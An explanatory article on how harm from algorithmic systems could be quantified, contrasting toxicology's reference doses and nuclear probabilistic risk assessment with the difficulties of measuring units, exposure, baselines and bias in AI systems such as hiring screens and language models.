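# Measuring harm from algorithmic systems: methods, standards and the missing common scale

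## How toxicology and engineering put numbers on risk

Measuring harm from algorithmic systems means stating, in numbers or at least in graded terms, how much damage software does when it makes decisions about people or shapes what they see. An algorithmic system is software that processes data to make, support or shape decisions or content, together with the people and rules around it. Examples include programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers, recommend videos or answer questions. The definition includes the people and rules because the same program can do very different amounts of damage depending on, for example, whether a loan officer has the time and authority to overrule it.

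There is no agreed way to put a number on the harm from an algorithmic system, though other fields have agreed measures for their own dangers. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) contrasts AI with mature fields whose practitioners share accepted measures, such as blood alcohol or radon level, and notes that US law caps the electricity a refrigerator of a given capacity may use in a year. For harm, the usual comparisons are the safe dose in toxicology and the accident frequency in reactor engineering.

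Four terms from toxicology and engineering also apply to software. A harm is a setback to the interests or rights of a person, group or society, judged against a stated baseline (what would have happened without the system, or with the human process it replaced). A hazard is a property or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm. Exposure is how many people encounter the hazard, how often and for how long. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

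Suppose a loan-scoring program underrates people with short credit histories. The underrating is the hazard, and the exposure is the 40,000 applicants the program scores in a year, once each. A harm occurs when the program turns away someone whom the bank's staff would have accepted and who would have repaid. The risk is the likelihood of such refusals combined with how badly they affect the people refused.

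### The toxicologist's safe dose

The standard account of chemical risk assessment is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Congress requested the study while critics were challenging federal decisions on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The Red Book separates risk assessment, describing how much harm to expect, from risk management, deciding what to do about it. Its opening chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, divides assessment into four steps.

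In hazard identification, assessors determine whether exposure to an agent can raise the incidence of a health condition. Studies of exposed people are the best evidence, but most chemicals have no such studies, so assessors usually rely on animal experiments, supported by cell tests and chemical resemblance to known carcinogens. Dose-response assessment relates the amount of exposure to the frequency or size of the damage, and the dose-response curve is the graph of that relation. Exposure assessment covers how much of the chemical reaches people, how often, for how long, and who those people are. Risk characterisation combines the curve with the exposure assessment to estimate how many cases of illness to expect, along with the uncertainty accumulated in the earlier steps.

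For effects other than cancer, the dose-response step often ends in a single number. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the procedure in *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993). The agency assumes that the body can compensate for small amounts of damage, so that below some threshold nothing adverse happens. Experimenters give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest one at which the animals show no significant adverse effect, the "no-observed-adverse-effect level" or NOAEL. Assessors then divide:

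reference dose = NOAEL ÷ (uncertainty factors × modifying factor)

Each uncertainty factor is normally 10 and accounts for one gap in the evidence. The modifying factor reflects the assessor's judgment of the data as a whole and is 1 by default.

Suppose rats in a long-term study show no adverse effect from a chemical at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) a day. The assessor divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The reference dose is 10 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg/kg a day, or 7 mg a day for a 70 kg adult. If people near a contaminated well take in 0.02 mg/kg a day, the ratio of their exposure to the reference dose is 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2, or one fifth.

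The calculation behind that fifth contains no probability of harm, so the figure does not mean a 20% chance of illness or a fifth of some known risk. This is why Chiu (2020) holds that most chemical "risk assessments" are really "safety assessments". A regulator can learn from them that an exposure is probably fine, but much less about what happens when it is not.

The reference dose also depends on the design of the experiment. In the EPA's own teaching example, a 90-day rat study finds no adverse effect at 5 mg/kg a day and clear liver damage at 25. The assessor applies a third factor of 10 because the study was short and a modifying factor of 0.8 because each group had 250 animals, so the reference dose is 5 ÷ 800, or about 0.006. Had the laboratory found no harmless dose, the assessor would have started from 25 and added a fourth factor of 10, giving about 0.003, half the previous limit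 for the same chemical. A more serious problem is that a small study can lead to a laxer limit, because experimenters are more likely to miss a mild effect when they test few animals. Partly for such reasons, assessors now prefer to fit a curve to all the data, as the National Academies noted in a review of the EPA's process. From the curve they read off a "benchmark dose", the dose that produces a chosen small increase in the effect. They still use the NOAEL where the data are too limited to fit a curve.

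The EPA describes the original choice of factors as "rather arbitrary", though later analysis of data gave them some support. It puts the uncertainty in a reference dose at perhaps a factor of ten, and warns against assuming that every dose below the reference dose is safe and every dose above it is harmful.

Cancer is harder, because the agency assumes that carcinogens have no threshold, so any dose carries some risk. Regulators therefore need to know the risk at very low doses, where nobody can measure it. The largest animal study that the National Academies committee knew of used 24,000 animals and aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, but regulators often care about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. So assessors fit a mathematical model to the data from high doses and extend it downwards, and several models fit the same data about equally well. For one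 nitrosamine, a type of carcinogen, the estimates from three such models of the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold range. Assessors can rule out some models as biologically implausible, but the committee acknowledged that the choice among the rest may depend on how cautious the assessor wants to be.

### The engineer's accident frequency

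Engineers cannot destroy large numbers of reactors to measure how often they fail, so they have to estimate the risk. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), about 50 commercial plants of the type it covered were running in the country. They had accumulated about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without any fuel melting. For the study, a team of 60 led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years estimating how often a melt would happen.

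Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the frequency of an accident by splitting it into events, giving each a probability and combining them. This can work even if the accident has never occurred, because parts such as pumps and valves fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured. An event tree starts from something going wrong and follows what could happen next, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one safeguard and traces back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

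Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. An emergency pump system should then start, and 1 time in 100 it doesn't. A backup spray should take over, and 1 time in 10 it fails too. Along the branch of the event tree where everything goes wrong, the analyst multiplies:

1/1,000 a year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000 a year

The 1 in 100 figure comes from a fault tree. In this example, the pump system fails if a valve sticks or if both pumps fail to start. The valve sticks 0.75% of the time. Each pump fails to start 5% of the time, so if the failures are independent, both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Adding the probabilities of a stuck valve and a double pump failure gives very nearly 1%.

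This multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If the pumps and the spray share a power line, and the spray always fails when the pumps do, the factor of 1 in 10 no longer applies. The accident then happens once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the analyst thought. Engineers call these common mode failures, and the NRC covered them in a separate appendix of the study.

After screening thousands of accident paths, the team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors it expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. It then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 combinations. It estimated that the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident with ten or more deaths at 1 in 3 million per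 plant per year, and of one with a thousand or more at 1 in 100 million.

### What can happen, how likely, how bad

The study's result was therefore a curve, with a frequency for each size of disaster. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, built a general definition on this kind of output. A risk analysis, for them, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

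R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Many engineers prefer a shorter definition, probability multiplied by consequences, which appears in TU Delft's online textbook page *Definition of Risk*. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because very different risks can have the same product. A 1-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death both give 0.001 expected deaths, yet few towns would regard them as the same problem. So "combined with" in the definition of risk need not mean "multiplied by". Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it in a liner is a small one because the ship is a safeguard.

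Critics of the reactor study had objected that the list of scenarios is never complete, and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. This acknowledges the unlisted scenarios, but it can't show that they are rare. By the standard statistics of rare events, 200 reactor-years without a surprise are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a surprise about every 67 reactor-years, which is about 300 times the study's estimated frequency of a core melt.

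The study soon drew criticism, which the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock describes in a short history also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*. Some officials had wanted the numbers to persuade the public that reactors were safe, and the executive summary presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the data allowed. An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The Commission disavowed the summary two months before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which destroyed a reactor. The study had listed small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident, so the method regained favour.

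The list of causes proved more reliable than the estimated frequency of core melts. By 1979 US plants had run for about 400 reactor-years, and at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted that year. One accident cannot refute so low an estimate, but it hardly confirms it. Earlier analysts had used fault trees only to compare designs, because the totals had a large potential for error, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC now regulates using both the probabilities and engineers' qualitative judgement.

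### What both methods need

Judgement fills many gaps in both fields, but it works on top of six things that toxicologists and reactor engineers can usually count on.

1. A unit of damage. Tumours, deaths and dollars are all countable. One common unit is not essential: the reactor study kept deaths, illnesses and property damage apart, and Kaplan and Garrick allow several kinds of damage side by side. But two assessors looking at the same event have to arrive at the same count.

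2. Measurable exposure. Toxicologists have milligrams per kilogram per day, and engineers have reactor-years and the number of people living downwind. The measure can be a stand-in. Toxicologists usually know the dose an animal swallowed and not the dose that reached its liver.

3. A stable object. A chemical is the same substance in the rat's feed and in the well. Reactors change, but slowly, and even so the NRC warned readers not to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, since those would be different plants.

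4. Failure modes known in advance. An event tree has only the branches that somebody drew. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a review that also covers attempts to adapt the method to AI, single out this assumption as a poor fit for systems that operate in open-ended settings. Toxicologists make a similar bet when they set the limit by the effect that appears at the lowest dose and assume that preventing it prevents all the others.

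5. Data on past failures. Engineers have maintenance records for parts, even where the whole has never failed. Toxicologists make their own data, by poisoning animals on purpose.

6. An agreed limit. This comes from outside the calculation. The reactor study's team declined to judge what risk is acceptable and left that to "a broader segment of society". Regulators and companies have since adopted such limits: EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety case for a British reactor design, reports core damage frequency per reactor per year for comparison with stated safety objectives. In toxicology the reference dose is a starting point, and one chemical can end up with different legal limits under different statutes.

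The US Department of Agriculture's procedure for evaluating proposals to bring in foreign species lacks several of the Red Book's four steps. Participants at a National Academies workshop on ecological risk agreed that the procedure was not risk assessment, but the committee in charge thought it did qualify as hazard identification, the first step.

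## Why algorithmic harms do not fit those methods

Algorithmic systems fall short on all six counts, though more on some than on others. Their assessors also face the question of how people would have fared without the system. Toxicologists settle the equivalent question by keeping a group of unexposed rats for comparison.

### Nothing common to count

Suppose an applicant misses out on a job because of a hiring program, an image generator draws every nurse as a woman, and a chatbot repeats a stranger's medical history. An assessor can roughly price the lost job as the wages the applicant would have earned before finding other work. The stereotype has no price and no particular victim, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether one picture is harmful or only ten thousand together are. The privacy breach has a victim, but the damage may consist of lost control or fear of later misuse,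 which leave no visible evidence, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*.

Courts price such damage when they have to. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. The Commission had earlier taken the view that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money, in its impact assessment for the EU's AI Act. The award settles one claim, but it does not establish how much such a breach should count relative to a lost job.

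One way to compare unlike harms is to stipulate conversion rates between them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels of severity and lists deaths, dollar damages and displaced jobs side by side at each level. The number of deaths rises more and more steeply from level to level, following a formula whose parameters were chosen to give practical-looking steps. The other measures are converted from deaths. The comparison works only for someone who accepts the conversion rates, and the measures have no obvious place for stereotyping.

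Another approach is to rank harms without a common unit. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) takes recorded incidents that already have severity ratings and calculates how far the ratings in each category of harm lean towards the severe end. Among direct harms, malicious content ranks highest at 0.36 and environmental harm lowest at 0.25. Among harms that raters only inferred, financial harm ranks highest. The index needs no prices, but it describes the mix of ratings within a category, not the total damage.

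### No obvious dose

For a program that screens job applications, the natural measure of exposure is the number of applications it scores. Suppose four employers each screen out half of their applicants. If the four decisions are independent, someone who applies to all four has a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of being rejected by all of them. If the employers all use the same program with the same criteria, the chance is 50%. Measured exposure is the same in both cases because each applicant is screened four times, but eight times as many people are rejected by all four employers when they share a program.

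*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) looked for it in data from pymetrics, a vendor of screening software, and found that 10% of applicants with four applications failed all four. Some people would fail four unrelated screens by bad luck, so the study compared figures like this with the rate for randomly assembled sets of applicants. It also found that very few people had been screened by the same model at different employers, so total reliance on one model can't explain much of the 10%.

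Even a perfect count of rejections would not settle how large the harm is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people jobless as a variety of algorithms would. Each firm hires the best-ranked candidate still available, so a candidate whom one firm passes over may get the next job. The shared algorithm probably does change who ends up without work, so an assessor who follows individual applicants might record a large effect where one who counts the unemployed would record none.

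The probability of harm also depends on which event the assessor chooses. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous advice in each conversation and holds 10 million conversations a year. The chance that it gives dangerous advice at least once that year is above 99.99%, and its developer could truthfully report either figure. Gasiola and colleagues add that small harms can accumulate, as when each of many social media posts affects a user's mental health slightly. Toxicologists can add up milligrams of a substance, but posts have no equivalent unit because the effect of each one depends on what it shows and who sees it.

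### Systems that change and fail in unlisted ways

A driving system that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, even though its software is the same (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). General-purpose language models are a harder case, since one customer may use a model to write advertisements and another may use it to answer medical questions. Developers also keep replacing their models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such improvements can suddenly shift the probabilities of the associated risks. Reactor engineers could draw on 200 reactor-years of experience with roughly similar plants, but a language model is likely to be out of date before anyone has collected a comparable record.

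A more basic problem than the long list of possible uses is that software does not fail at random. Fault trees work for pumps and valves because these break more or less randomly, at rates that engineers have measured. Software failures, Khlaaf explains, are systematic, meaning that a design mistake causes them and only a design change removes them. Fault trees multiply the probabilities of separate failures, which assumes that the failures are independent. Two pumps may fail independently, but two identical copies of a program, given the same input, will usually make the same mistake, so a backup copy adds little protection.

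Machine learning makes the problem worse because developers design how a model learns, not what it learns, so they can't predict its likely failures from the design. Faults in the ordinary code around the model can also cause failures. Khlaaf cites a case in which a "not a number" error (the result of an undefined calculation) led to uncontrolled acceleration. An analyst could add that branch to an event tree afterwards, but it is much less clear how they would have known to include it beforehand.

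Khlaaf proposes borrowing from automated driving the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Assessors would then carry out a separate risk assessment for each use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. This helps by giving the analyst a bounded set of situations to consider, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. In Khlaaf's illustration, a language model that produces biased text gets a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf leaves the problem of narrowing such a range to later research.

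### Few records and no pass mark

Records of past failures are sparse and depend on who chooses to report, so missing records can be mistaken for safety. Suppose a developer reviews 100 conversations and finds nothing harmful. If the developer equates probability with observed frequency, it will report a risk of zero. But at 95% confidence, the harm rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300,000 harmful conversations in 10 million. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk suits the company. They note that anyone who equates probability with observed frequency has a reason to collect less data.

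The sixth requirement, an agreed limit, is missing even where the law mandates measurement. New York City requires employers that use hiring software to have an outside auditor test it for bias and to publish the result. But the law sets no threshold for compliance, as Piorkowski and colleagues observe, so no test result can put an employer in violation of it.

### The difficulties NIST lists

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) is the opening part of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its section 1.1.1 sets out seven difficulties in measuring risk:

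- Companies build on software, hardware and data from others. The developer and the company using the system may measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its methods.
- New risks emerge during use, and organisations need ways to spot and measure them.
- Reliable metrics are scarce. NIST admits to a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" and warns that metrics can oversimplify, invite gaming, or miss differences between groups.
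- A measurement early in a system's life may give a different result from a later one, since some risks lie dormant and grow as the system adapts.
- Results from a laboratory may not match what happens in ordinary use.
- Some systems are inscrutable, because of their design or because their makers documented them poorly.
- A system that replaces or assists people needs a human baseline for comparison, and this is hard to construct because machines do the tasks differently.

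NIST also cautions that failure to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is either high or low.

The list covers changing systems and unforeseen failures fairly well, but none of its seven entries addresses what unit to use for the severity of a harm. In the next section of the framework, NIST declines to prescribe a tolerable level of risk and leaves organisations to define their own where no rules exist. NIST concedes that while questions about tolerance remain open, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts. It is now revising the document.

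### Harmed compared with what?

The human baseline is last on NIST's list, but it affects every other figure. Its importance is easiest to see in attempts to define harm mathematically. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if the person would have been better off without it. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a chosen default action:

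harm = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is an outcome that might have followed from the default action, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum runs over the possible values of y\*. The "max" keeps only the cases where the person would have done better under the default, so gains to some people can't cancel losses to others.

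Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive on either treatment, compared with 50 without treatment, so the average benefit is the same.

Of every 100 patients, Treatment 1 saves 30 and harms none, since everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20. If its effects are independent of the disease's, half of those 20 would have recovered untreated, so it saves 40 people and harms 10, for the same net gain of 30. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer Treatment 1 for this reason, and that an algorithm trained only on survival rates could not tell the two apart. They multiply harm by a "harm aversion" weight λ and subtract the result from the value of a choice. If survival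 counts as 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, get different figures for the same drugs. They build on a yes-or-no definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) and replace the default action with a default level of wellbeing, d. If an action caused outcome o where an alternative would have led to o′, then

harm = max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o))

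and the assessor takes the largest value over all the alternatives. Since good treatments exist, Beckers and colleagues set d at being cured. Treatment 1 now does harm whenever a patient dies on it who would have survived on Treatment 2, which is 80% of its 20 deaths, or 16. Treatment 2 harms all 20 of the patients who die on it, because the drug kills them before the disease can.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
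|---|---|---|
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Harmed, by the definition of Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, by the definition of Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

The medical facts are the same in the last two rows. Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, even though half the patients die. This is a good objection to minimising harm alone, but a weaker one to the full rule that Richens and colleagues propose, because that rule also counts survival. Under it, leaving everyone untreated scores 0.5, which beats Treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues also allow other defaults, such as standard clinical practice, but then someone has to choose which one to use.

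The choice of default can reverse a decision. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a drug keeps a patient stable at a wellbeing of 0.5, while surgery leads either to full health, worth 1, or to death, worth 0. Suppose the surgery kills one patient in ten. If the default is full health, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is better. If the patient has grown used to the drug and the default is 0.5, the drug does no harm and the surgery does an expected harm of 0.05, so the drug is better.

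Banks face the same choice with loan software. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 creditworthy applicants, and the bank's staff would have refused 1,500. On average the program is an improvement. But if the staff would have accepted 400 of the 1,000, the program has harmed those 400, and compared with a better program on the market it may have harmed more. Unlike the doctor, the bank can ask staff to judge the same applications and compare the results, but only while it still has staff who do the job unaided. Jackson and colleagues see a similar problem in cybersecurity, where it is becoming harder to find attacks carried out without AI to use as a baseline.

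Even with an agreed default, data alone often can't show how many people an action harmed, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A randomised trial would show 80 survivors in 100 on either drug and 50 in 100 without one. Under the bounds that *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) applies to trials, each drug could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100. The two drugs would produce the same trial results, so the figures of 0 and 10 come from assumptions about how the drugs work.

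Sawant and Stensrud also show that choosing treatments by counting the people harmed can lead in a circle. In their invented example, a doctor can respond to latent tuberculosis with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or nothing. At least half of patients do better on the strong drugs than on nothing, and at least half do better on the weak drugs than on the strong ones, but at least two thirds do better on nothing than on the weak drugs. A doctor who always switches to whatever helps at least as many people as it harms ends up back at the original option or at a worse one.

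They prefer to give each outcome a value and compare averages, which can't rank options in a cycle. If the six possible outcomes score from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects), all three options average 3.5. But averages also made the two treatments in the earlier example look equal, and they require a numerical value for every outcome, which nobody has for a stereotype.

### Too young, or impossible to add up?

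The more hopeful explanation for these gaps, which Piorkowski and colleagues argue most directly, is that the field is young. Researchers already have tests for a model's accuracy, fairness, leakage of private data, resistance to attack and explainability, but they haven't agreed on which tests to use or what scores are acceptable. The system of test procedures, labels and standards for refrigerators' electricity use, including the legal limits, took decades to build. Piorkowski and colleagues hope that trials such as AI Verify, a testing scheme run by Singapore's government, will speed up the development of an equivalent system for AI.

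Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, draw the same lesson from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals: tests should reflect real use, researchers should keep refining them, and there should be institutions to uphold them. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) likewise expects safety evaluations and standards to take many years to develop and calibrate. Toxicology offers some encouragement, since the EPA adopted its factors of ten first and data supported them later.

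The refrigerator analogy has a weak point, because engineers could measure kilowatt-hours long before anyone set a limit on them. The decades of work went into procedures and limits for a quantity that nobody disputed. By contrast, Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 fairness metrics, which partly reflect different views of what fairness is. Refining the arithmetic won't show whether any of these metrics captures the concept it is named after, which is a question of construct validity.

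*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) makes the strongest case for the less hopeful explanation. Choosing a fairness metric means choosing one idea of justice over others, and combining privacy and discrimination in one score means deciding how much each matters. The right choice also varies by setting. Doctors usually worry more about missing a sick patient than about alarming a healthy one, whereas criminal courts worry more about convicting the innocent than about freeing the guilty. More research can show how a program comes to discriminate, but not how much discrimination to accept. The paper contrasts this with workplace safety, where data on the exposures at which people fall ill can at least inform a limit. It also argues that some values, such as human dignity, should not be traded off at all.

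Adding up harms across people raises the same kind of problem. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority. Their formula can include a penalty for harm that falls disproportionately on an identifiable group, but someone still has to list the groups and set the size of the penalty.

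Beckers and colleagues also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Many people think one early death is worse than 5 million headaches, and that 5 million headaches are worse than 5 million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death by driving to buy a painkiller. But they also think exposing 5 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death from poisonous gas is worse than one death. These judgments are circular if the two risks are equally bad. Beckers and colleagues remove the circle by noting that people shrug off small risks from familiar activities and exaggerate those from frightening new ones. This seems right as psychology, but a regulator must still decide whether the official measure of harm should weight risks the same way.

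None of this rules out measurement altogether, since the reactor study also lacked a single unit of damage and an agreed limit. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms that have no price. Court decisions that one right outweighs another provide part of the ranking, and assessors can add a coarse scale such as low, medium, high and very high. Such a ranking can show which of two systems threatens the more serious harm, but not whether a thousand medium harms are worse than one very high one, which a regulator with a limited budget often needs to know.

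Immaturity better explains the scarcity of failure data and much of the trouble with unlisted failure modes, since better reporting and testing would help with both. Incommensurability better explains the missing limit and common unit. It also explains much of the baseline problem, because no experiment can show whether a patient's outcome should be compared with a cure or with no treatment. Both explanations apply to exposure. Companies could log every screening and conversation, but whether to report harm per conversation, per person or per year depends on what one wants to prevent.

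Neither explanation fits instability very well. Algorithmic systems change because companies update them and customers find new uses for them, and both could happen more slowly. A regulator could require a new assessment for every major version and every sensitive use, though this would delay releases and raise costs.

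## Turning a named harm into something measurable

To quantify harm, an assessor has to decide which harm to measure and then find an indicator, something observable that stands in for it. For a refused loan, the harm and the indicator are nearly the same, because the bank records every refusal. Stereotyping is much harder to measure, because it leaves no such record and readers who absorb a stereotype may never notice.

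### Choosing the harm

Published taxonomies of harm offer a starting point. Researchers build them by reviewing the literature, sorting recorded incidents or merging earlier taxonomies. One merged database lists 777 risks from 43 taxonomies, according to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025). A widely cited 2023 taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues has only five types of harm. The table lists them, with the number of published measures that *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found for each.

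| Type of harm | What it covers | Example of a measure | Measures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, including loss of privacy or control | How often an attacker correctly infers a private detail | 231 |
| Social system | Large-scale effects on society | Carbon emissions from training a model | 205 |
| Allocative | Denial of a good or an opportunity, such as a job or a loan | Ratio of two groups' loan approval rates | 198 |
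| Representational | The way a system portrays or ignores a group | Strength of stereotyped associations between words inside a model | 104 |
| Quality of service | Worse performance for some groups | Gap in precision between groups | 53 |

The five types of harm are useful for sorting but too broad to measure. "Representational harm" covers a slur, a stereotype and a group's complete absence, and Truong and colleagues criticize benchmarks (standard tests with a scoring rule) for often naming only a broad category like this. The types also overlap. If a program approves fewer loans for women, the refusals are an allocative harm, but they may also reinforce a belief that women are bad with money. When a measure could fit more than one type, Rismani and colleagues had to classify it by how its creators had described it.

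An assessor with a taxonomy still has to decide which harm to measure first. Truong and colleagues suggest considering how common each harm is, how severe it is and how it is spread across groups. For a medical chatbot, they would prioritise misdiagnosis in under-served communities over differences in the style of its answers. This is sensible but a little circular, since frequency and severity are what the assessor is trying to measure. In practice the assessor starts from a rough guess and revises it.

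### Attributes, hazards and harms

Researchers who have a harm in mind often measure something that comes before it. Rismani and colleagues borrow a chain of terms from safety engineering to show the difference. An attribute is an observable property of a system, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that contain insults. A criterion is the limit on that share. If the share goes over the limit, the chatbot is in a hazardous state. The harm is what people then experience, such as the humiliation a user feels when reading an insult.

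A dose-response curve connects the first step in this chain to the last for a chemical in drinking water, but someone would have to do the equivalent research for insults.

Rismani and colleagues examined how far along the chain existing measures reach. They screened about 1,600 papers, mostly from computing journals and conferences between 2017 and August 2023, and kept 257 that proposed ways to measure whether systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. For each of the 791 measures in these papers, they recorded which part of the system it assessed and which attribute, hazard and harm it related to.

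They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm that users later experienced. About 57% of the measures examined the model, 43% its output, and 25% how users interact with the output (some measures count more than once). None of the 104 measures of representational harm covered user interaction, so researchers were measuring stereotypes without studying anyone who encountered them. Just 27% of all the measures came with an explicit criterion. Only a few papers, all on energy and emissions, discussed how to use their measures for long-term monitoring.

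The counts in the table also overstate the coverage. Of the 205 measures under social system harm, 139 assess transparency, such as how well people understand a model's decisions, and none assesses cultural, economic or political effects. The review itself is limited because the lead author did most of the classifying and the main search, which ended in August 2023, missed most of the work on today's generative models.

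### Four levels between an idea and a number

One reason for the gap, according to Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, is that machine learning researchers tend to skip a step. They recommend a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, whose field has spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy. It has four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people mean by a term.
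- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which specifies what to observe.
- The measurement instrument is the set of procedures that produce the numbers, such as instructions for human raters, classifiers and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the numbers themselves.

Gender stereotyping in children's stories is one example. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked language models for bedtime stories about children who grow up to do a particular job. The background concept of stereotyping includes leaving women out, giving them only certain jobs, and praising women for kindness and men for brilliance. A systematised concept has to select from these. One option is to say that a model stereotypes to the extent that its characters have the gender that dominates their job in real life.

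The instrument turns this definition into steps. In an earlier version of the study, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) generated at least 30 stories for each of 40 jobs, half of them mostly female in real life and half mostly male. They counted the pronouns in each story, classed the story as male or female by majority, and dropped any story without gendered pronouns. Then they calculated

stereotype score = average over all jobs of (share of stories that fit the stereotype − share that go against it)

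They also used two other formulas. "Skew" is the male share minus the female share, averaged across jobs. "Neutrality" is the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign, so 0 means a perfect balance in every job.

The choice of formula matters a great deal. Suppose model A writes 27 of every 30 stories about men, whatever the job, while model B writes 27 of every 30 about whichever gender dominates the job.

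| | Stereotype | Skew | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Model A hardly writes about women at all, yet it gets a perfect stereotype score because its male nurses cancel out its male carpenters. Someone who thinks that leaving women out is stereotyping will reject this result, and a more accurate pronoun counter won't change their mind, because they disagree with the definition. Wallach and colleagues want to keep arguments about definitions separate from arguments about instruments, partly so that users, policymakers and members of the affected groups can debate definitions without having to read code.

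Two well-known benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, show what happens without this step. Both define stereotypes only broadly, so their crowdworkers had to use their own understanding of the term and could disagree about, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts.

### What an invalid measurement looks like

A stereotype score can't be checked against a correct answer, so Wallach and colleagues recommend assessing its construct validity by gathering several kinds of evidence on whether it measures stereotyping. The bedtime stories illustrate the main kinds.

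Content validity concerns whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept, and whether the instrument matches the definition. The pronoun counter fails the first test if a model writes about equal numbers of male and female doctors but describes the men as brilliant and the women as kind. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, members of the affected groups point out that a list of demeaning phrases omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

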